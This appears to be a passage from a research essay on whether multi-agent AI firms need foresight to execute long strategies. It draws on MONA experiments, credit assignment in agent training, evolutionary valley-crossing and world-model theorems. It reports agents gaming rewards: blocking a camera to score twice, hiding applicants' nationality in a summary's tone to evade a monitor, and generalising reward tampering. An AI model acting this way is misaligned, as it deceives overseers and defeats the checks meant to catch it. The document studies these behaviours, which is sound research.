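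The loan experiment had a similar design. A model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that deciding by the applicant's cash flow was correct in 70% of cases and deciding by nationality was correct in all of them. The model received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

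MONA roughly reached that limit and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when it made the decision. When the experimenters swapped only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with those of the trained one. Early in training, the untrained copy did almost as well, so the summaries relied on how any such model responds to a gloomy text. The two steps adapted to each other only later, which improved the trained model's results and made the untrained copy's worse. The model did not have to find a private code by luck, because it could build on a crude version that already worked.

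The third experiment used longer runs of up to 50 moves. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data the original team released. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

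These rates come from PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that needs no model of the grid. PPO learned to block the camera from rewards alone, which supports the reply. Farquhar and colleagues also ran the experiment with value iteration, which computes the best moves from a complete description of how the grid responds to each one. Its success doesn't support the reply, because value iteration is a planner in the strict sense.

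MONA worked even though models encountered the undesired strategies during training. In the coding experiment, models under both methods tried them. In the camera experiment, the team also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent dropped the habit in about the time it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. An agent that has found a delayed strategy gradually stops taking its early steps unless some information about the outcome reaches those steps during training.

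Information about later steps can still reach the model through the approval for a single step. In a variant of the loan experiment, an untrained model completed each run, and the approval for the trained model's summary depended on the decision the untrained model reached. The trained model went back to hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, even though it still learned from one step at a time.

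When training does not pass outcomes back to the early steps, the overseer has to supply the foresight. In the camera experiment, the approval scores came from a policy that value iteration had computed in advance, so the MONA agents' foresight came from that planning. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that MONA could produce a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder even to top players, because an overseer would not have approved it beforehand. On this evidence, passing rewards back to earlier steps and having foresight can substitute for each other, at least on tasks of this size.

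One unsuccessful experiment more closely resembles a company of many agents. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected that agents trained on the whole series would learn to take turns and win each auction for a penny. The agents tried this by stating their limits, hinting at them or encoding them in an opening bid, and their rewards rose. They then went back to bidding up to their limits. The team suspects that updating two agents at once and using much longer runs disrupted the learning. The agents were also rivals, unlike departments that share a firm's profit. Still, training can lose a profitable strategy after agents have found it.

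### How language-model agents learn long tasks

Developers of language-model agents now use end-to-end training on a large scale. In the usual setting that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent works through a task in many steps, gets no reward on the way and receives a 1 or a 0 at the end. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), lets the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores:

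Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, so in a successful run, a search that found the crucial document gets the same credit as a search that led nowhere.

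Training with only a final score works better than one might expect. In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, a set of purchases in a simulated online shop. Before training, the model completed 4.1% of the ALFWorld tasks and 5.2% of the WebShop tasks. GRPO with only a final score raised these rates to 72.8% and 56.8%.

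Dividing the credit more finely improves performance further. Li and colleagues start with the program that checks whether a task has succeeded. For a flight booking, it might check that a booking exists, that the price is within budget and that the route is correct. Their method traces each check back to the actions that produced the fact being checked, and gives those actions additional credit or blame. Where the record is incomplete or ambiguous, it leaves the original credit unchanged. With this change, the same small model reached 91.0% on ALFWorld and 81.7% on WebShop. Li and colleagues note that a link between an action and a check does not prove that the action caused the success.

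Wang and colleagues assign credit according to the model's confidence. They show that an uncertain choice produces a larger update than a confident one, even if both were correct. The expected squared size of the gradient is 0.9 for an agent that picks evenly among ten options, and about 0.19 for an agent that is 90% sure of one option and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine. Their method therefore strengthens updates for confident steps, weakens them for uncertain ones, and adds a bonus for steps after which the model is less uncertain about what to do next.

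Corcoll and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the record of a finished run and identify the earlier events that probably contributed to the reward. The method moves the reward to those events in proportion to their estimated importance, and can then repeat the process to credit what made each of them possible. In one run of Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, an agent had earned 4 points by collecting wood, making a wooden sword and mining stone. The method first divided the 4 points among these achievements. In the next round it moved some of the points to building a table and making a pickaxe, without which the agent could not have mined the stone.

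When the game gave a reward only at the end of up to 1,000 steps, PPO did barely better than random play. The new method got about twice as much reward as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to assign credit, and its advantage was largest on the longest runs. However, the advantage depended on what the language model had already learned about the world. On a video recommendation dataset where the model's input was mostly anonymous codes, the method did worse than ordinary training with a reward at every step.

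In the case of the supplier firm, these refinements weaken the reply. A program that checks separately for a supplier, a larger plant and reserved output contains its author's knowledge of the strategy's parts. A language model that explains why the firm survived the shortage uses knowledge of how cash reserves lead to takeovers. Neither looks ahead during the run, but both rely on the kind of causal knowledge a planner would use.

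Researchers are creating signals for individual steps because signals about the outcome alone become uninformative as tasks grow longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found this pattern throughout its survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents.

### Training may produce a planner

End-to-end training might also create foresight, which is unnecessary according to the reply. Language models are first trained to predict the next word in existing text. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so this training doesn't reward choosing a word that would make the rest easier to predict. Training on outcomes, by contrast, gives an action credit for everything it helps to bring about by the end of the run. One argument is that a model becomes more goal-directed as more of its training is based on outcomes and as its tasks become longer and require more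 general problem-solving. On this view, a model with enough of this training would pursue outcomes in general and seek resources and influence as means to them.

This argument is about incentives and does not include an experiment. A planner is useful when each run brings a different shortage with different suppliers for sale, because no fixed option is then right every time. If the same shortage came up in every run, six fixed options would be enough to earn the full profit, however long the runs were. The argument is therefore stronger for agents trained on a wide variety of tasks than for agents trained on one.

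If it is right, the reply is compatible with the original argument, as in Elster's account of how natural selection produced human foresight. The company would then contain a planner, and the reply would explain only where the planner came from.

### Where the first success comes from

All the methods so far learn from runs that have already gone well. In GRPO, if every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds 4.1% of the time, like the small one on ALFWorld before training, has a 28% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Six supplier agents that choose at random have a one-in-a-million chance per run, or eight in a million per group, so on average they would go through 125,000 groups to get the first useful comparison.

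The small model got its 4.1% from earlier training on text, much of which describes how people find, clean and heat things, so it did not have to discover these tasks from scratch. The undesired strategies in the MONA experiments were also easy to find, since they took two steps with a language model or a few dozen moves on a small grid. None of these experiments tested a long strategy that was both new to the model and without any sign of progress along the way.

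A developer can make up for rare successes by running many fast simulations. If a simulated run of the firm takes one second, a million runs take less than twelve days on one computer. This directly challenges premise 3, which limits the number of attempts the firm can make. The approach stops working when the strategy gets longer, because twelve decisions with ten options each give a trillion possible sequences, and running them all would take over 30,000 years on one computer and about 32 years on a thousand.

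The simulation must also contain the shortage and respond correctly to each decision. A simulator that does so is a world model. Using it to try out sequences of decisions before the firm takes any of them is planning in the strict sense, even if the developer does it and no agent in the firm takes part. If a firm learns only from real runs, end-to-end training assigns credit well enough that the firm doesn't need a planner, but this training can begin only after the firm has succeeded by some other means.

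## The reply from small steps that each pay

According to this reply, a strategy can reach its first success through a series of smaller ones, so premise 1, that every step before the shortage brings a cost or nothing, is false. A firm that owns its supplier when the shortage comes may have got there through several changes, each kept because it saved money at the time. To an outsider who compares the first year with the last, the series looks like one long plan, but none of the firm's agents had to look beyond the next set of accounts.

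### The supplier purchase in stages

We can illustrate this with invented figures. The firm spends $100 million a year on the component and borrows at 6%. One component maker earns $24 million a year, pays all of it to shareholders and has a market value of $300 million. At first the firm buys on the spot market, ordering from whichever maker is cheapest that day.

| Step | Gain in the first year | Cost in the first year | Net gain |
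|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a three-year contract with the maker | $4.0 million from a 4% discount | None | $4.0 million |
| Leave a $20 million deposit with the maker in return for priority | $2.0 million, because reliable deliveries allow a smaller stock of spare components | $1.2 million in interest | $0.8 million |
| Buy a tenth of the maker's shares for $30 million | $2.4 million in dividends, plus $1.2 million in interest saved because the maker returns the deposit to its new shareholder | $1.8 million in interest | $1.8 million |
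| Buy the other shares for $351 million, 30% above their market value | $21.6 million in profits | $21.1 million in interest | $0.5 million |

Local search would keep all four changes. The purchasing agent can sign the contract, the finance agent can pay the deposit and the acquisitions agent can buy the shares, each to improve its own figures. Some steps also make later ones more attractive. The maker can return a deposit only because the firm paid one, and without the saving from that return, the first shares would bring in $0.6 million instead of $1.8 million.

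The series can break at any step. If the spot price falls by more than 4%, the contract loses money and the purchasing agent will not renew it. If deliveries are already reliable, the deposit costs $1.2 million and saves nothing. If the maker reinvests its profits instead of paying dividends, the first shares lose the firm $0.6 million a year. The full purchase has the thinnest margin. It breaks even at a price one third above market value, and at 40% above market value the firm loses about $1.1 million a year. The firm may also show the inability to wait that Elster describes and abandon the series because something else pays better, such as a bigger discount for an exclusive ten-year contract.

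Ownership covers only three of the six decisions in the original example. The other three are keeping the staff, expanding the plant and reserving its output, and each can pay off early. Higher wages pay for themselves if resignations are stopping production, and a new machine does so if the maker is turning away orders. Reserving output pays off in a shortage of a few weeks. If such shortages happen every year, the sales agent can learn to supply its own firm first, and it will already be doing so when the long shortage begins. Without these short shortages, reserving output has no intermediate payoff.

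### How many attempts the small steps save

If a right decision pays at once and the firm keeps it, the firm can work on one decision at a time. An agent that picks at random among ten options needs ten attempts on average, so six decisions take 60 attempts, compared with a million when only the complete strategy pays. In general, when there are *n* decisions with *m* options each and a payoff follows every *g* decisions, the average number of attempts is

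(n / g) × mᵍ

| Decisions needed for each payoff | Attempts for six decisions | Attempts for twelve decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 12 | – | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Doubling the length of a strategy only doubles the number of attempts needed, as long as the payoffs stay equally close together. But a single long gap between payoffs restores most of the difficulty. If only the first and sixth decisions pay, the firm needs 100,010 attempts.

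If the firm needs one quarter to judge each attempt, 60 attempts take 15 years, which is feasible for a single firm. If each decision paid whether or not the others were right, the six agents could search at the same time and would need about 24 quarters on average, or six years. In the staged purchase they can't all search at once, because the personnel agent can't set wages at a company the firm doesn't own.

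These figures depend on the firm recognising a payoff when it gets one. A discount is easy to recognise because it appears on the invoice. But a 2% improvement is hard to detect in a profit that varies by 20% for other reasons, so the firm might drop the right decision after one bad quarter.

A completed step also has to stay in place while the firm works on the next. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts and whose customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so a call undoes only a small part of his work. Simon estimates that if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus takes about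 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. A fuller count, which includes the work in the units Hora completes, gives about 2,000.

Hora's units only have to hold together until he needs them, and need not be useful on their own. Similarly, a firm may keep a partial strategy that only breaks even, because nobody has a reason to reverse it. Simon also suggests that Alexander the Great could build his empire quickly where large, stable states already existed. A firm that buys a component maker has a similar advantage, since the maker's founders have already worked out how to make components for their own profit.

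### An experiment with and without intermediate payoffs

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether a complex ability can evolve when simpler abilities bring no benefit. They used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 26. Every population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors changed, inserted or deleted instructions, at first about once in every four or five copies. Each run lasted almost 16,000 generations, measured at the original program's speed.

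A program got more processing time, and so copied itself faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The only logic operation in the instruction set was NAND, which returns 0 if both digits are 1 and otherwise returns 1, so programs had to build every other function from it. Performing a function multiplied a program's processing time by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of NAND operations the function needs. The hardest function, EQU, returns 1 wherever the digits of two numbers match. It needs five NAND operations, so performing it multiplied processing time by 32. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues wrote for it had 19 instructions.

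They then changed which functions earned this reward.

| Functions with a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU had more opportunities to find it, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. They tried an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. Even so, they tried only a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. Fifty failures in a row make a true success rate above about 6% unlikely, but they do not rule out EQU evolving this way.

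EQU could evolve without a reward for any particular simpler function. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each of the eight simpler functions in turn, and then for each pair. EQU still evolved in at least one of the ten populations under all 36 conditions. If business strategies work similarly, a firm could skip the deposit or the minority stake and still end up owning its supplier, provided enough other steps pay.

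Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent. Of these steps, 45 improved the program, 48 made no difference and 18 harmed it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost its ability to do so. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a preceding mutation that was harmful when it appeared.

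Critics of the foresight argument can point out that a function with dozens of interdependent parts evolved in almost half the populations without any planner. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and removing any one of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions, and nearly all of the new instructions were in place before the program could perform EQU. Someone who saw only the finished program would miss this history and might conclude, from the odds of 35 correct instructions appearing together, that it must have had a designer.

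Defenders of the foresight argument can point to the 50 populations that never evolved EQU. They can add that simpler functions were rewarded only because the experimenters chose to reward them, with a reward that doubled for each extra NAND operation. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the charge that they "stacked the deck", and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler functions. This is a good reply in biology, but it doesn't tell us whether a takeover has useful simpler versions, and the foresight argument requires only that some strategies have none.

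The three populations that went through a harmful mutation contradict premise 2 in its strict form, because the mutation survived long enough to become useful. But in each case the success came at the next step, whereas the original supplier strategy has a long run of costly steps. Barton and Zuidema (2003) also point out in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, that mutations are unusually frequent in Avida. Suppose the first mutation of a pair arises at rate μ₀ and lowers fitness by a fraction δ. It survives for about 1/δ generations, during which the second mutation arises at rate μ₁. Useful pairs therefore appear at a rate of about μ₀μ₁/δ, compared with μ₀ for a single useful mutation. If both rates were 100 times lower, useful single mutations would be 100 times rarer and useful pairs 10,000 times rarer.

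### Crossing a stretch that does not pay

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long a population takes to get past intermediate forms that bring no benefit. In the simplest case, two mutations together raise fitness by a fraction *s*, while the first mutation alone either leaves fitness unchanged or lowers it by δ.

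Most lines of descent that carry only the first mutation die out within a few generations, but a few last much longer by chance. If the mutation is neutral, a line lasts *T* generations with probability about 1/*T*, and by then it has about *T* members, so it has had about *T*² opportunities to produce the second mutation. A few long-lasting lines therefore produce most of the successes, even though the intermediate form stays rare in the population. If the first mutation is harmful, a line almost never grows much beyond 1/δ members, so it has fewer opportunities.

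The average waiting time in generations is

τ ≈ 1 / (N μ₀ √(μ₁s)) if δ is much smaller than 2√(μ₁s)

τ ≈ δ / (N μ₀ μ₁s) if δ is much larger than 2√(μ₁s)

where *N* is the size of the population. The formulas hold if *N*μ₀ is well below 1 and the population is large enough for the second mutation to arise while the first is still rare.

For example, take a population of 100,000 with μ₀ = 10⁻⁶, μ₁ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ and *s* = 0.1. If the first mutation is neutral, the wait is

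1 / (0.1 × 0.002) = 5,000 generations

If it lowers fitness by 2%, the wait is

0.02 / (0.1 × 4 × 10⁻⁶) = 50,000 generations

If both mutations had to occur in the same generation, the population would wait about 2.5 million generations.

Weissman and colleagues extend the calculation to longer stretches. If each later mutation has the same rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, their formulas give these rough waiting times.

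| Intermediate forms in a row | Wait if all are neutral | Wait if each is 2% less fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 generations | 50,000 generations |
| 2 | 35,000 generations | 25 million generations |
| 5 | 200,000 generations | 3 × 10¹⁵ generations |

Premise 1 groups harmful steps with neutral ones, but they affect the wait very differently. Going from one intermediate form to five makes the wait about 40 times as long if the forms are neutral, and about 60 billion times as long if each is slightly harmful. The argument for foresight is therefore much stronger for strategies whose early steps are harmful than for those whose early steps merely bring no benefit.

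An industry has far fewer members than these populations, but firms try new things much more often than once in a million generations, and some keep an unprofitable business for years. Suppose that each year 1% of firms without a component maker buy one for some reason, and 10% of the owners sell theirs. Out of 1,000 firms, about 90 will own one at any given time, even if ownership never pays in an ordinary year. When a shortage comes, some of those owners may be well placed to profit from it. A firm that strictly follows its quarterly results will already have sold its component maker at the first loss.

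Firms also copy practices from one another, which resembles the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, find that a low rate of mixing can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude. A high rate can make the crossing practically impossible in a large population if the intermediates are harmful enough, because mixing also separates the useful mutations it brings together. Likewise, a rival that copies a firm's large plant extension without the reserved output pays for the building but gets no protection from the shortage.

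### Selection by profit

In the example of the 90 owners, firms that bought a component maker for unrelated reasons benefit from the shortage. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, generalizes from cases like this, arguing that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever reasoning led to the results. According to Alchian, foresight may help a firm do the right thing, but it is not necessary.

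He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still travelling, and an observer might think they had planned well. If the petrol supplies then move to a different road, some stranded travellers can set off again, although nobody has changed route. In the same way, every surviving firm in an industry might own its supplier even though none predicted a shortage.

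Alchian adds that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, so he isn't claiming that they act at random. Because they copy imperfectly, they sometimes introduce an improvement by accident, and others then copy that.

He distinguishes the probability that some firm tries a kind of conduct from the probability that it survives once tried. Profits and losses directly affect only survival. If one road in ten has petrol, a thousand travellers will almost certainly include some who picked a road with petrol. If only one road in a million has it, the chance that any of them did is about 0.1%. Selection can therefore explain how the supplier strategy spreads through an industry after a firm has found it. It explains the first success only if firms could reach the strategy through partial versions that survive.

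Alchian's argument also weakens Elster's presumption that a successful indirect strategy is evidence of foresight. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer has a lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Similarly, a firm that bought three suppliers just before three shortages may be a survivor among thousands of firms that bought suppliers at random times. Its record is good evidence of foresight only if we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

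### Training AI systems in stages

Developers can create intermediate payoffs deliberately. *h1* (2025) describes a way to train language models for long chains of reasoning using only short problems. The method joins these problems into longer and longer sequences and rewards only the final result. The paper reports that this greatly improved reasoning on long problems, whereas training on long problems from the start used data inefficiently. This may be because full-length successes are rare at first. A model that gets each part right half the time completes an eight-part sequence once in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter sequences raises its reliability to 90% per part, it succeeds in 43% of attempts, so full-length training has many successes to reward.

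*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) proves that, for certain kinds of tasks, rewarding subgoals reduces the computation needed to reach the goal. When several routes lead to the goal, an agent rewarded for subgoals may miss the shortest one. An agent rewarded only at the end finds it, but needs much more computation. Similarly, a firm that works its way up through contracts and minority stakes may pay more in total than one that buys the maker at the start.

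In both papers, researchers chose the intermediate stages, so some of the foresight again came from the developer. The reply is more convincing when nobody arranged the intermediate payoffs, as with a supplier's discount.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in stages on easier ways to game a reward and found that the behaviour sometimes carried over to harder ones, though at small rates. This differs from local search, in which a firm keeps a new step only after it has produced a payoff. With carry-over, an agent may take a step that has never produced a payoff because it resembles earlier steps that did. Carry-over could therefore help a company of AI agents get through a series of steps without a payoff, but small rates in one experiment are little evidence of how long that series could be.

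### A purchase with no halfway version

A firm may not profit from making only part of a large purchase. Alchian himself doubted that trial and error would lead firms to the best course of action. For that, a firm would have to know whether each trial had succeeded, and its results would have to keep improving without setbacks. He thought the evidence was strongly against either condition holding in economic life. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down again, or jump, to reach the top of the mound.

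The staged purchase has this problem at its last step. A firm can test a contract or a deposit on a small scale, but it can't test control that way. A tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the dividends but no power to make the supplier turn rivals away in a shortage. In a simple case, the firm gets that power only when it holds more than half of the votes, and it has to pay a premium for them. Rivals that buy from the supplier may also leave rather than depend on a competitor. If their departure cuts the supplier's profit by a tenth, the full purchase loses the firm about $1.9 million a year instead of gaining it $0.5 million.

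Local search would then stop at the minority stake. Even if the first two of the original six decisions cover their own costs, the firm still has to get the takeover, the staff, the plant and the reserved output right together, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If 1,000 firms each made an attempt every three years, the first success would take about 30 years, and nearly every failure before it would include a loss-making takeover. An industry might find the strategy by luck in that time. But a firm picked in advance has only one chance in 10,000 of getting all four decisions right at its first attempt, so luck would be a poor explanation if it succeeded.

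## Whether success at multi-step tasks shows a model inside the agent

If end-to-end training has built a planner inside the agents that carry out the supplier strategy, it is not a counterexample to the need for foresight. Some researchers have tried to prove that any system that succeeds at long tasks must contain a model of its world, and others have looked for plans inside trained networks.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

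*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea that control requires a model back to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, in which Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a model.

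Their own theorem concerns predictive world models. They prove that if an agent is competent at a wide range of multi-step goals, its behaviour determines an estimate of each transition probability, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. This holds regardless of how the agent was designed or trained. They conclude that training a general agent on rewards alone cannot avoid the difficulty of modelling the world.

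The simplest goal in the paper's framework is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a chain of these goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth* is the number of goals in the chain. If we count each decision as one goal, the supplier strategy has a depth of six. A composite goal gives the agent alternative sequential goals, and its depth is that of the longest one. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

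The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 succeeds at least 80% as often as the best agent would. If the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent achieves it at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every composite goal up to depth *n*. It also assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, in which the probabilities never change and the agent always knows the current state.

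### How choices reveal probabilities

To see how the proof works, suppose an inspector wants to use the personnel agent's behaviour to estimate how likely a certain pay package is to keep the engineers of a newly bought component maker. The true probability is 0.3. The inspector sets the agent a composite goal: use the package in ten takeovers, and have the engineers stay either in at most *r* of them or in more than *r*. The agent must begin with a different action for each of these two targets, so its first action shows which one it is pursuing.

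| *r* | Chance that engineers stay in at most *r* takeovers | Chance that they stay in more than *r* | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

The best agent switches targets at *r* = 3. The inspector can infer from this switch alone that the probability is roughly between 0.26 and 0.35. More takeovers would narrow the range.

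A less competent agent's choices give a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may choose the worse target whenever that target is at least half as likely as the better one. This is true at both *r* = 2 and *r* = 3, so the agent might switch at any value of *r* from 2 to 4.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

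where P is the true probability. For a transition of probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound at depth 11 is

√( 0.5 / (10 × 0.8) ) = 0.25

and at depth 51 it is

√( 0.5 / (50 × 0.8) ) ≈ 0.11

The next table gives the bound for the same transition at other depths and failure rates.

| Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
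| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The entry of 0.71 is uninformative because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But at depth 501, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a fairly accurate model.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a shortage has a 1% chance of starting in a given year, the bound at depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.2 is about 0.022, so the agent could behave as if shortages never happened and still satisfy the theorem. The bound falls to half the true probability only at a depth of about 990. This matters for the supplier strategy because, outside our simplified example, a firm would often be preparing for a rare event.

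### Immediate goals, and a test in a small world

A second theorem concerns agents that only pursue goals they must achieve at the next step. Even if such an agent behaves perfectly, we can't infer anything about the size of a transition probability from its behaviour. To keep the engineers until next month, the personnel agent only has to know which package works best. It would make the same choice whether that package worked 95% or 5% of the time, as long as the others did worse.

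This gives some support to those who argue for foresight. A firm needs no world model to serve only this quarter's goals, but it must have one to be competent at many long-term goals. End-to-end training over three-year runs could produce a firm with that long-term competence.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records became competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which roughly halved with each fourfold increase in the depth of goals the agents could handle. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold in more cases than its proof covers, though a real business has far more than 20 states.

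Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the inspector's two targets does at least half as well as the best agent, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The bound is also looser, at about 0.21 instead of 0.11 for a transition of probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.2 and a depth of 51.

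Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as keeping the engineers in all of the next three takeovers or losing them in all of the next five.

### Having a model without planning

These theorems don't apply to a firm that has learned the supplier strategy by rote. It has one goal and makes the same six decisions each time, so an inspector can't observe how it chooses between goals. Suppose the strategy costs 30 and pays 100 if a shortage comes. If we assume the firm would have dropped a strategy that lost money on average, we can infer from its behaviour that the chance of a shortage is at least 30%, but not whether it is 40% or 90%.

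Even a versatile firm may have an accurate model of only part of its business, such as takeovers but not shortages. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that responds only to the current situation will exceed that rate on at least one goal at some depth. They therefore replace the assumption of general competence with a local one. If an agent does well on goals whose success depends on a single transition, its implied estimate for that transition must be accurate.

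The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A shop might learn from years of sales how many umbrellas to order each month. Its orders would then contain information about rainfall, even if nobody in the shop forecasts the weather. Similarly, a policy can contain information about each action's consequences without any process using that information to compare plans.

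Cifuentes describes an agent that, in the partly observable case, achieves the proof's test goals as well as possible by choosing the right target at the first step and then moving at random. The goals have no deadline, so random movement eventually leads to every situation they require. The agent needs the right probability for its first choice, but it doesn't have to work out a route. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents lost something by taking longer, and the supplier firm does have a deadline.

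People also use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. By this usage, nearly every competent firm has a world model, so having one doesn't show whether a firm has foresight. To show that a system plans, researchers have to look at how it arrives at its actions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

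Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some pushes are irreversible and make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no explicit world model. It has three layers and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

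Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those evaluations when it acts. This definition is close to the definition of a planner used so far, except that it allows the world model to be implicit.

They first checked whether the network represents its future moves. For each square, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of this information.

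When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions on the board, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the team made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the network had 15 extra rounds of computation, and the routes matched the agent's later moves more closely.

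To test whether the network's representation of a route caused the agent's moves, the team built 400 levels, each with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The team changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

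| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The intervention changed the agent's plan without forcing any single move, and the agent then followed the new plan for the rest of the level.

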